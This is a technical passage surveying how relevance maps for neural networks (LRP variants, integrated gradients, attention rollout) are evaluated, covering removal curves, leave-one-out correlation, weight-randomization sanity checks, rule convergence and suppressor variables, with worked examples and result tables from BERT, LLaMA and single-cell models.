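A random order gives the same curve on average in both directions, so its average gap is zero. Achtibat and colleagues measured gaps of −0.01 and −0.07 for random maps in their two language tests, both within the margin of error. Finding the largest possible gap is impractical, because a sentence of 20 tokens has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible removal orders and any of them could be the best. A gap is therefore informative only when compared with other gaps from the same model, data and method of removing features.

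### Correlation with leave-one-out

The other test compares the scores themselves with leave-one-out. For each input, one computes the Pearson correlation between the relevance $R_i$ and the leave-one-out score $L_i$ of every feature,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(L_i - \bar L)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (L_i - \bar L)^2}}$$

and then averages r over the inputs. A value of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together in fixed proportion, and a value of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

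Correlation depends on the size of the scores, but it measures only the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise complete input. The curves remove features cumulatively, so they can detect effects that appear only when several features are gone, though they don't take the size of the scores into account.

### Two tests on the same BERT models

You and colleagues ran both tests on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. They fine-tuned one copy on the single sentences of SST and another on the full film reviews of IMDB. To remove a token, they masked it so that no other token could attend to it, and they recorded the logit of the predicted class. For leave-one-out, they removed one token at a time on both datasets. For the curves, they removed single tokens on SST but blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens on IMDB to save computation, so the gaps for the two datasets aren't on the same scale.

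| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: curve gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: curve gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP has a clearly higher correlation than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the average output is 0.05 for AttnLRP, 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for leave-one-out. When the least relevant are removed first, it is 0.88, 1.00 and 1.11. This helps explain the split result, because AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens whose removal ruins the prediction, while CP-LRP is better at finding the tokens the model doesn't need. Leave-one-out differs from AttnLRP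 in the same way as CP-LRP does, but by more, which fits the higher correlation between leave-one-out and CP-LRP.

Integrated gradients did worst. On IMDB its gap is negative, so removing its top-ranked tokens hurt the prediction less than removing its bottom-ranked ones. Its correlations of about zero are harder to interpret. You and colleagues rescaled the maps, as they did for the digit networks, and this can flip a map's sign, so positive and negative correlations may have cancelled in the average. Attention rollout also barely correlates with leave-one-out, but its gaps are well above zero, so it puts the tokens in a somewhat useful order even though its scores bear little relation to the size of the effects.

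You et al. also switched from AttnLRP's attention rule to CP-LRP's layer by layer. On SST, using CP-LRP's rule in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than using it in every layer. Using it in every layer except the first gave a correlation of 0.52 and a gap of 0.98. This second hybrid matches CP-LRP on one test and beats both pure rule sets on the other, but they tried more than thirty settings, so part of its lead may be luck.

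The same experiment shows that the SST ranking by gap is fragile. Changing the rule in the first layer alone moved the gap from 0.79 to 0.98, while the gaps for AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ by only 0.04. The difference in correlation (0.22 versus 0.52) is much more stable, and it grows fairly steadily as more of the later layers switch rules.

You and colleagues conclude that the middle and later layers benefit most from the switch, on both measures. Their IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30 and left the gap almost unchanged at 6.37. Switching the last four left the correlation at 0.25 and raised the gap to 6.75, the same as for full CP-LRP. Tuning the rules for one of these tests would therefore mean changing different layers than tuning them for the other.

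### Why leave-one-out is a weak reference for repeated evidence

On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out is 3.14, about half the gap for either LRP variant. This is odd because leave-one-out is supposed to be the reference method. Part of the reason may be that leave-one-out measures each token alone, while the IMDB curves remove tokens in blocks of 16.

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

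and all three inputs equal 1. The output is 1. Setting x₁ to zero leaves it at 1, because x₂ still supplies the maximum, and setting x₂ to zero leaves it at 1 because of x₁. The third input does nothing. Leave-one-out therefore gives (0, 0, 0), although removing x₁ and x₂ together takes the output to zero. It can't distinguish two features that jointly determine the output from one that the network ignores.

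A map of (0.5, 0.5, 0) would do better on the curves. Removing its top-ranked features first gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and removing the bottom-ranked one first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a gap of 0.25. Leave-one-out scores all three features equally, and breaking the tie at random gives an average gap of zero. However, a map gains nothing in the correlation test by splitting the credit between x₁ and x₂, because the leave-one-out scores have no variation to correlate with.

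LRP doesn't always produce the sensible map here. A network can compute the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When the inputs are equal, the ReLU outputs zero, so the ε-rule assigns all the relevance to x₂. Swapping the two inputs in the formula assigns it all to x₁, and averaging the two formulas assigns half to each input. So a map can miss repeated evidence as well, depending on how the network computes the function.

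Film reviewers often repeat their verdict in different words, such as "dull", "tedious" and "a waste of time", so a classifier that loses one of these phrases still has the others. The more often the verdict recurs, the smaller each leave-one-out score becomes. Consistent with this, Achtibat and colleagues found that AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect on the output, had a gap of −0.20 on IMDB reviews, lower than that of a random map.

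CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out drops from 0.52 on SST sentences to 0.26 on the longer IMDB reviews, but this comparison can't show whether repetition in the longer texts causes the drop. You et al. suggest a similar explanation, that longer texts may have more correlated features. If longer inputs simply made leave-one-out a worse reference, though, we would expect AttnLRP's correlation to fall too, and it goes from 0.22 to 0.25. The two datasets also come with separately fine-tuned models, and a whole review contains plot summary and digressions that a single sentence doesn't. An experiment that shortened or padded the same reviews and kept the model fixed could separate these explanations.

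### The same comparison on other models

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and supported it largely with curve gaps. They used 4,000 texts for each language test. For IMDB, they froze LLaMA 2-7B and trained only a new final layer, which classified 93% of the reviews correctly. For Wikipedia, they gave the model the first 512 tokens of an article and explained its prediction of the next word.

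AttnLRP led in both tests, by margins well beyond the reported errors of 0.15 or less. On Wikipedia, a method that weights attention rollout by gradients came second, ahead of CP-LRP, with a gap of 9.79. On IMDB, AttnLRP had a larger gap than CP-LRP, but You and colleagues found the reverse with BERT on the same dataset. The two teams used different models and may have replaced tokens differently, so neither result refutes the other. Together, they show that neither attention rule is more faithful for film reviews in general.

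Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on biological data in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They used three frozen models that take the gene activity of a single cell as input, each with a linear classifier on top that predicts the cell's type. Two are Cell2Sentence models, which are ordinary language models (Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B) that receive a cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. The third, scGPT, is a transformer built for gene data. The test removes genes in order of relevance and tracks the classifier's logit.

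| Study | Model and input | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB reviews | 2.50 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | 10.93 | 7.85 | 4.05 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-410M, gene lists | 1.283 | 1.198 | 1.160 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Gemma2-2B, gene lists | 0.945 | 1.085 | 0.068 |
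| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | scGPT, blood cells | 5.140 | 4.948 | −1.576 |

Of the three single-cell models, AttnLRP's attention rule did better on two and CP-LRP's on one. The differences are between 4% and 15%, and the results have no error bars. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this test to choose the rules for the rest of their study, so each model's winning score is the best of several attempts and probably a little too high. The comparison is still useful for choosing a method, because both LRP variants beat every alternative on all three models. Integrated gradients nearly matched them on Pythia but did much worse than a random map on scGPT.

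In a separate experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explained a model that predicts how a cell responds to a change in one of its genes. They ranked the genes on one set of cells and ran the removal test on another, which guards against overfitting the rankings to particular cells. The gaps were about 0.5. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in one part of this model hardly changed the rankings, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 depending on which cells' relevance the researchers counted.

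The same model has a separate input that specifies which gene is altered. Removing that input lowered the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. Ignoring signs, the relevance that LRP had assigned to the input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the resulting changes in output. LRP agreed with leave-one-out much more closely here than either rule set did on BERT. This may be because no other input carries the same information, so the model cannot compensate when it is removed.

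### A grammar test without removal

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues instead collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two forms. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "keys" should determine the verb form. A map scores well if it ranks the verb's subject among the most relevant words.

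The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It covers only sentences where the model chose the right form. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides up the output logit and, like CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.149 |
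| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, can't explain why the results differ between model families, since the models have mostly similar parts. The size of the gradient does badly in most comparisons, but it scored 0.718 on BERT-base, slightly ahead of AttnLRP. On Llama-3.2-1B it scored only 0.366, close to chance.

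This test compares a map with an annotation, so strictly speaking it measures plausibility. It is stronger than most such tests because grammar determines which word should matter and the model got the answer right. But other words often indicate grammatical number too. In "these old keys are", a model could infer the plural from "these", and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. The result also depends on careful annotation. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scores about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected one.

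### Removal changes more than one thing

Every removal test runs the model on inputs it has probably never encountered, such as a sentence with half of its words masked or a photograph full of black squares. The output might then fall because the input is strange, rather than because the model was using what was removed. You et al. list this among the limitations of their leave-one-out scores.

Taking the gap between two curves is a partial remedy, and Achtibat and colleagues adopted it for this reason. Suppose that after k removals the strangeness of the input lowers the output by $s_k$, whichever features are missing. Both curves then contain the same error, and it cancels:

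$$(a_k - s_k) - (b_k - s_k) = a_k - b_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the outputs that the two curves would show without the error. The error does not cancel when it depends on which features are removed. For example, removing the verbs from a text may cause a larger error than removing the commas. A map that ranks verbs highly would then score better because of that error.

The choice of replacement value can also change the result. Studies of images have used zeros, random noise and black pixels. Replacing an already black region with black pixels changes nothing, so the region appears irrelevant even when the model relies on it being dark.

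The effect shows up in the simplest possible model. Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (1, 2), where the output is 7. The ε-rule gives (3, 4). Leave-one-out with zeros as the replacement also gives (3, 4). But suppose the features are columns in a patient record, with average values of 0 and 1.5 across all patients. Replacing each one by its average lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, and the ranking flips. In general a linear model with weights $w_i$ and replacement values $b_i$ gives

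$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

so the exact agreement between LRP and leave-one-out in linear networks holds only when the replacement is zero. Both sets of scores are legitimate. Zeros measure a feature's whole contribution, while averages measure what is unusual about this patient. A map that does well with one replacement and badly with the other may just be answering the other question.

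Text has no obvious zero value to substitute for a removed token. One can delete the token, which shifts the positions of all the later ones, replace it with a blank, or block attention to it, as You and colleagues did. Because attention weights must add up to one, blocking a token increases the attention to the rest, and this alone can change the output.

### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker et al. (2018) addressed the problem of strange inputs by retraining. Their benchmark removes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. The altered test images therefore resemble the images the new model was trained on. You et al. list retraining benchmarks as a separate kind of faithfulness test from leave-one-out and the curves.

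Masking an input and retraining without it are separate tests because a retrained model is a different model. For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a faithful map puts its relevance on the tag, and masking the tag in a photograph would lower the classifier's output. But erasing the tag from every photograph and retraining might well produce a classifier that recognises horses by their shape, with almost the same accuracy. The tag would then appear unimportant under the retraining test, even though the map was right about the original model.

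Conversely, a map that ignores what the model does and marks the most informative part of each image would do well after retraining, because no new model could make up for the loss. Retraining therefore measures how much information about the target is lost when the features are removed. This is useful to know about a dataset, but someone who wants to know whether an existing model relies on a shortcut needs to test that model.

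### Checking the sign

The colors in a map also indicate direction, in that red features should have raised the model's score and blue ones should have lowered it. The gap is a poor check of this. Adding the same amount to every relevance value keeps the features in the same order, so the gap stays the same even if no blue features remain. The correlation with leave-one-out doesn't change either.

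*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) addresses direction separately. The test removes a feature and compares the sign of its score with the direction in which the output moves. A violation occurs when

$$R_i \cdot \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big) < 0$$

that is, when a feature with a positive score turns out to have been holding the output down, or the reverse. The paper covers six tasks and a range of methods based on attention, among them raw attention weights, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and a partial form of LRP that stops at the attention heads.

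Some of these methods can't pass in full. Attention weights and their products are never negative, so raw attention and rollout give the wrong sign to every feature that suppresses the output. The z⁺-rule has the same problem when it starts from a positive score. AttnLRP and CP-LRP can produce negative scores, but not always where they should. In the attention head discussed earlier, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, both give the second token positive relevance even though masking it raises the output.

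The sign test has the same weaknesses as leave-one-out. When evidence is repeated, removing one copy barely changes the output, so there is no sign to compare, and a different replacement value may reverse the direction of the change. The test is also easy to confuse with a weaker one, which expects positive relevance on the subject of the verb and zero or negative relevance on every other word. When Arras and colleagues tried this weaker test, AttnLRP and CP-LRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45, below the 0.5 that random signs would score. They concluded that the measure was at fault, because nothing requires the other words to count against the right verb form.

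### Running the tests on a single map

Published gaps and correlations are averages over many inputs, so a rule set with a good average can still produce a bad map for a particular input. The removal tests can also be run on a single map. Each curve takes one run of the model per removal step, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens removed in blocks of 16 needs 625 runs per curve. Removing the same prompt's blocks in random orders shows how large a gap can arise by chance.

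It helps to look at the MoRF and LeRF curves separately before subtracting one from the other. On SST, AttnLRP and CP-LRP reached similar gaps from different curves. The MoRF curve matters most for finding the words a prediction needs, while the LeRF curve matters for shortening a prompt without changing the answer. Repeating the test with a second replacement value shows whether the result depends on the value chosen.

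Removing features in groups addresses the problem of repeated evidence. If a map highlights three phrases that express the same opinion, and removing each one alone does nothing, the next step is to remove all three at once and compare the effect with that of removing three low-ranked phrases of similar length. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0, which removing either one alone cannot do.

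## Testing whether the map depends on the model's weights

A neural network's weights store what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers destroys that learning. If a relevance map looks the same afterwards, it cannot have been showing anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test. The test alters the model and keeps the input fixed, unlike removal tests, which alter the input.

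### Randomizing one layer after another

The main version of the test resets the top layer to random weights, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. It then repeats this one layer further down each time, keeping the earlier resets, until the whole network is random. A second version resets a single layer and leaves the others trained, to show which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, a photo classifier that they reset in 17 steps, and on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

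"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also randomizes the data by shuffling the training labels. It trains the same architecture on the shuffled labels until the network has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares that network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. This takes a full training run, but it compares two trained networks instead of a trained network and one with randomized weights.

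Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in these tests. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical when early layers were reset, but they confirmed that the maps do not depend on the last layer.

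The gradient × input results matter most for LRP, because LRP's ε-rule gives nearly the same scores in ReLU networks. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A linear model with four inputs shows how both can happen. For the input (0, 0, 5, 4), weights of (1, −2, 2, −1) give scores of (0, 0, 10, −4). Random weights of (3, 1, −2, 2) give (0, 0, −10, 8). The absolute scores have the same order in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1, while the signed scores have a rank correlation of −1. Inputs of zero get a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the map of a digit on a black background will always look like the digit.

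### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions. Each backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix. Each column lists the shares that one neuron passes down. Under the z⁺-rule, no share is negative and each column adds up to one. A full backward pass multiplies many such matrices together.

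Take three layers of two neurons each, with the layer nearest the input on the left:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}0.54&0.48\\0.46&0.52\end{pmatrix}
$$

If the two top neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", explaining "cat" means starting with a relevance of (1, 0), which gives the first column, (0.54, 0.46). Explaining "dog" means starting with (0, 1), which gives the second column, (0.48, 0.52). The two maps differ by only 0.06 per input, which is the product of the differences between the columns of each layer's matrix, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3. Multiplying by the same three matrices again would shrink the difference to 0.0036.

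The same arithmetic explains why the maps fail the randomization test. Suppose we add more layers on top, with any weights. If these layers pass down non-negative relevance that sums to one, the first input's share must still lie between 0.48 and 0.54, so the layers nearest the input determine most of the map.

In the limit, all the columns point in the same direction and the product has rank one:

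$$
Z_1Z_2Z_3\cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad (c\,\gamma^\top)v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c
$$

The map is always a multiple of the same vector c, whatever relevance v starts at the top layer. Sixt and colleagues prove this for a sequence of non-negative matrices that converges, provided the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron receives input from only a small part of the image.

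Negative shares can prevent the collapse. In the two-input network $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)$, at the input (1, 2), the first hidden neuron passes down shares of 1/3 and 2/3 under either rule. The second passes down 2 and −1 under the ε-rule, but 1 and 0 under the z⁺-rule. For each input, the two neurons' shares therefore differ by 5/3 under the ε-rule and by 2/3 under the z⁺-rule. Over many such layers, the first difference would grow and the second would shrink.

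### Which rules failed and which passed

Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network and two large photo classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They reset weights and also computed maps for a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The methods that converge produced almost identical maps for both classes. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

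Without changing the trained weights, they also started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For the z⁺-rule, the median similarity in the six-layer network was above 0.999999.

Several of the rules they tested belong to the αβ family, which weights positive shares by α and negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule.

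| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ε-rule with ε near 0 | No convergence |
| z⁺-rule, including deep Taylor decomposition | Strong convergence |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | Convergence despite the negative shares |
| αβ-rule, α = 5 and β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| ε-rule in dense layers, αβ-rule in convolutions | Maps change on VGG-16, mostly in coarse brightness; not fixed on ResNet-50 |
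| Guided Backprop, PatternAttribution, Excitation Backprop | Convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |

DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the interaction prevents convergence. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion also avoid convergence because they either use the unmodified gradient or never propagate through the layers.

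One attempted fix, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result depends more on the class, but the two maps are nearly equal, and the later layers influence neither of them more than before.

This failure could mislead someone checking whether a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the early layers of the horse classifier respond to the sharp lettering of the copyright tag, but the later layers discard that signal. A z⁺ map might still highlight the tag. Sixt and colleagues note that the problem is hard to see in photo datasets with one object per image, and that it may be harmless where simple local features are enough to determine the answer, as with some signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

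The problem recurs in newer methods. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained network into two networks with non-negative weights and apply LRP to the pair. On VGG-16, one version of this method placed the highest-scoring pixel on the labelled object in 87% of images, compared with 68% for ordinary LRP with the γ-rule at the input. But its maps hardly changed when they randomized the last three layers. They attribute this to the non-negative weights. A map can therefore highlight the right object while depending very little on how the network classifies it.

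### What a randomized network keeps

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank methods. Most of them also worked on the original LRP paper. They point out that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants do badly on this test but clearly beat gradient methods in a removal test that blurs the top-ranked regions of an image. They give two kinds of reasons why the two tests give different results.

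The first is that resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones trained. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give that patch a score near zero both before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomized. For example, a neuron with random weights might have ten inputs with an activation of 10 and ten with an activation of 1. If the strong group raises the neuron's sum, the chance that the weak group raises it more is about 3%.

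Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues reset one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance flowed through the skip connection, though the small part that went through the reset layer did change. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

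Their other objection concerns the measure of similarity. Many studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. It multiplies a factor for average brightness by a factor for shared pattern. For patches A and B and a small constant k, the pattern factor is

$$
\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}
$$

Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor tiny. Low similarity counts as success, so noise gets close to the best possible score. Rank correlation and normalised squared error have the same weakness. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass the test easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which probably explains some of the gradients' good results.

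The choice of measure can also decide whether a method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test of a map built into an image transformer. After full randomization of the model's weights, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which suggests a failure, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in each map was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth, non-negative maps almost always have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) rank their two features in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.995.

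The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the maps from a trained model and a random one could be expected to differ visibly. Guided Backprop passed the test on this task. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the test, one that averages over noisy samples and another that avoids pairwise similarity measures.

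I find the case against ranking convincing, but it doesn't refute the evidence against the z⁺-rule. The experiments with other classes and random relevance vectors produced nearly identical maps from intact networks, so whatever survives randomization can't explain the similarity. Neither can noise, which makes maps less alike. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that changing the weights should change the map, and they recommend the test as a yes-or-no check.

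### What this means for transformers

The rank-one argument does not apply directly to AttnLRP or CP-LRP, because both normally use the signed ε-rule in linear layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for instance, uses AttnLRP in this form. Bakish and colleagues sum only the positive entries to get a token's final score, but they do this after propagation, so it doesn't create a chain of non-negative matrices.

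The γ-rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for image transformers, is at greater risk of convergence. In the two-input network, the difference between the columns falls from 5/3 at γ = 0 to 1 at γ = 1, and approaches 2/3 as γ grows. A large γ in every layer could therefore bring back the convergence. Attention rollout is at even greater risk because it only multiplies non-negative matrices.

A search of arXiv found no weight-randomization test of either transformer rule, AttnLRP or CP-LRP. You et al. compared the two by changing the inputs rather than resetting the weights. The signed rules give reason to expect a pass, but the gradient × input results are no substitute for testing AttnLRP, which treats attention and normalisation differently.

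A language model makes it easier to check whether a map depends on the output being explained, because every prompt has many possible next tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the difference between two tokens' logits. For a fixed forward pass, the backward rules are linear in the starting relevance, so the result equals one token's map minus the other's. If the two maps are nearly the same, their difference is close to zero everywhere, and the map for the preferred token gives little information about why the model preferred it to the other.

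### Running the test and reading the result

The easiest check leaves the model unchanged and compares the maps for two different outputs on the same input. Ideally, the input contains evidence for both outputs, as a photograph of a cat and a dog does. If the maps match apart from scaling, the method probably can't explain why the model favors one output over the other.

To test whether the map depends on the weights, one saves the maps for a fixed set of inputs, then resets the model from the top using its original initialisation scheme. The natural way to reset a transformer is block by block, as *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) does with a non-LRP method. The maps should explain the same target logit throughout, and the test should use several random seeds in case one gives an unusual result. Signed rank correlation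 and the overlap of the top-ranked features are more informative together than either is alone. Recording the output logits at each step also helps, because transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward layer, so resetting one block may change the output very little.

If the logits change a lot but the map does not, the map doesn't reflect what the reset layers contribute, and one should not use it to find out what the model learned in them. It may still reflect the earlier layers. If neither changes much, the result is inconclusive, and one should reset more layers before concluding that the method is at fault.

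A pass shows only that the weights affect the map somehow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A random number generator, for example, can pass them without explaining the model. A pass also gives no reason to prefer a method whose similarity falls to 0.1 over one whose similarity falls to 0.3. Choosing between methods that both pass requires removal tests on the trained model.

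## Telling a feature the model uses from one that merely correlates

Suppose a model predicts a disease from patient records, and the relevance map for one patient gives a large score to age. Removal and randomization tests help to show whether that score reflects the model's computation, but not why age matters to it. There are several possibilities:

- Age affects the risk of the disease, and the model uses it as its developers intended.
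- Most of the older patients in the training data came from a hospital that treats severe cases. Age predicts the diagnosis in that data but not elsewhere, and the model has learned a shortcut.
- Age has no link to the disease. Blood pressure does, but normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model uses age to correct the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable.
- The model ignores age, and the score comes from the propagation rule.

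Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), who think suppressors are common in real datasets, give the blood-pressure example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A map that highlights age is unfaithful only if the model ignores age. If age is a shortcut, the map is right but the model is flawed. If age is a suppressor, the map and the model may both be fine, but a doctor who concludes that age raises the risk has misread the map.

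Changing the age in a record and running the model again shows whether the model ignores age. Comparing patients' ages with their diagnoses shows whether age by itself is linked to the disease, which is how one recognises a suppressor. Telling a shortcut from an intended feature is harder and takes medical knowledge or data from another hospital, because the model's computation can be identical in both cases.

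### A score on a feature the network ignores

Take the network

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

If neither input is negative, both ReLUs pass their sums on unchanged, x₂ cancels, and the output is x₁. At the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron is 2, the second is 1, and the output is 1.

The ε-rule gives the first neuron a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of −1. The first neuron splits its 2 equally between the inputs, and the second passes its −1 to x₂. The map is (1, 0), the same as the leave-one-out scores.

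The z⁺-rule drops the negative contribution at the output, so the first neuron gets the whole relevance of 1 and splits it equally. The map is (0.5, 0.5), and x₂ gets half of the relevance even though no change from one non-negative value to another would affect the output. The γ-rule falls in between. It gives x₂ the share

$$\frac{\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

which is zero at γ = 0, a third at γ = 1, and approaches a half as γ grows. A user who raises γ to get a cleaner map therefore also risks putting relevance on features that cancel out.

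In a ReLU network, the ε-rule with ε near zero assigns no relevance to a feature if small changes to it leave the output unchanged, because the rule matches gradient × input and the gradient for that feature is zero. AttnLRP and CP-LRP don't guarantee this, because their rules for attention and normalisation layers differ from the gradient.

A network may also ignore a feature only over part of its range. At (1, −1) the example network outputs 0 instead of 1, so x₂ affects the output when it is negative. This makes no difference for pixel brightness, which can't be negative. For other inputs, the user has to decide which values count as realistic before saying that the model ignores a feature.

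### A score on a feature that cancels noise

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, explain suppressors with two features and a linear model:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Here s is the quantity to predict and d is an unrelated disturbance. The first feature is s + d and the second is d, so subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly.

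With s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. The ε-rule gives (4, −3). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 3, so leave-one-out also gives (4, −3). The map passes the removal test even though x₂ by itself carries no information about the target. Passing a removal test therefore doesn't show that a feature is informative.

Retraining doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose s is 1 or −1 with equal probability and d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier that uses both features is always right, one that uses only x₁ is right about 63% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right half the time. Removing x₂ and retraining lowers accuracy by about 37 percentage points, which would make x₂ look highly informative.

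Averaging maps over a dataset hides the difference between the two features. In this example, the mean absolute relevance is about 2.5 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂. But the relevance of x₂ is always −d, regardless of the input's class. If s is −1 and d is still 3, the map is (2, −3). Comparing the values of x₂ across classes in the data would show that x₂ is not a predictor.

### Linear problems with known answers

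*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a benchmark of 8 × 8-pixel images. The class signal consists of two blobs on the left, one at the top and one at the bottom. A disturbance unrelated to the class consists of two blobs along the top, one on each side. The two patterns overlap in the upper left corner, and correlated noise covers the whole image. Any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive, because no pixel there is related to the class.

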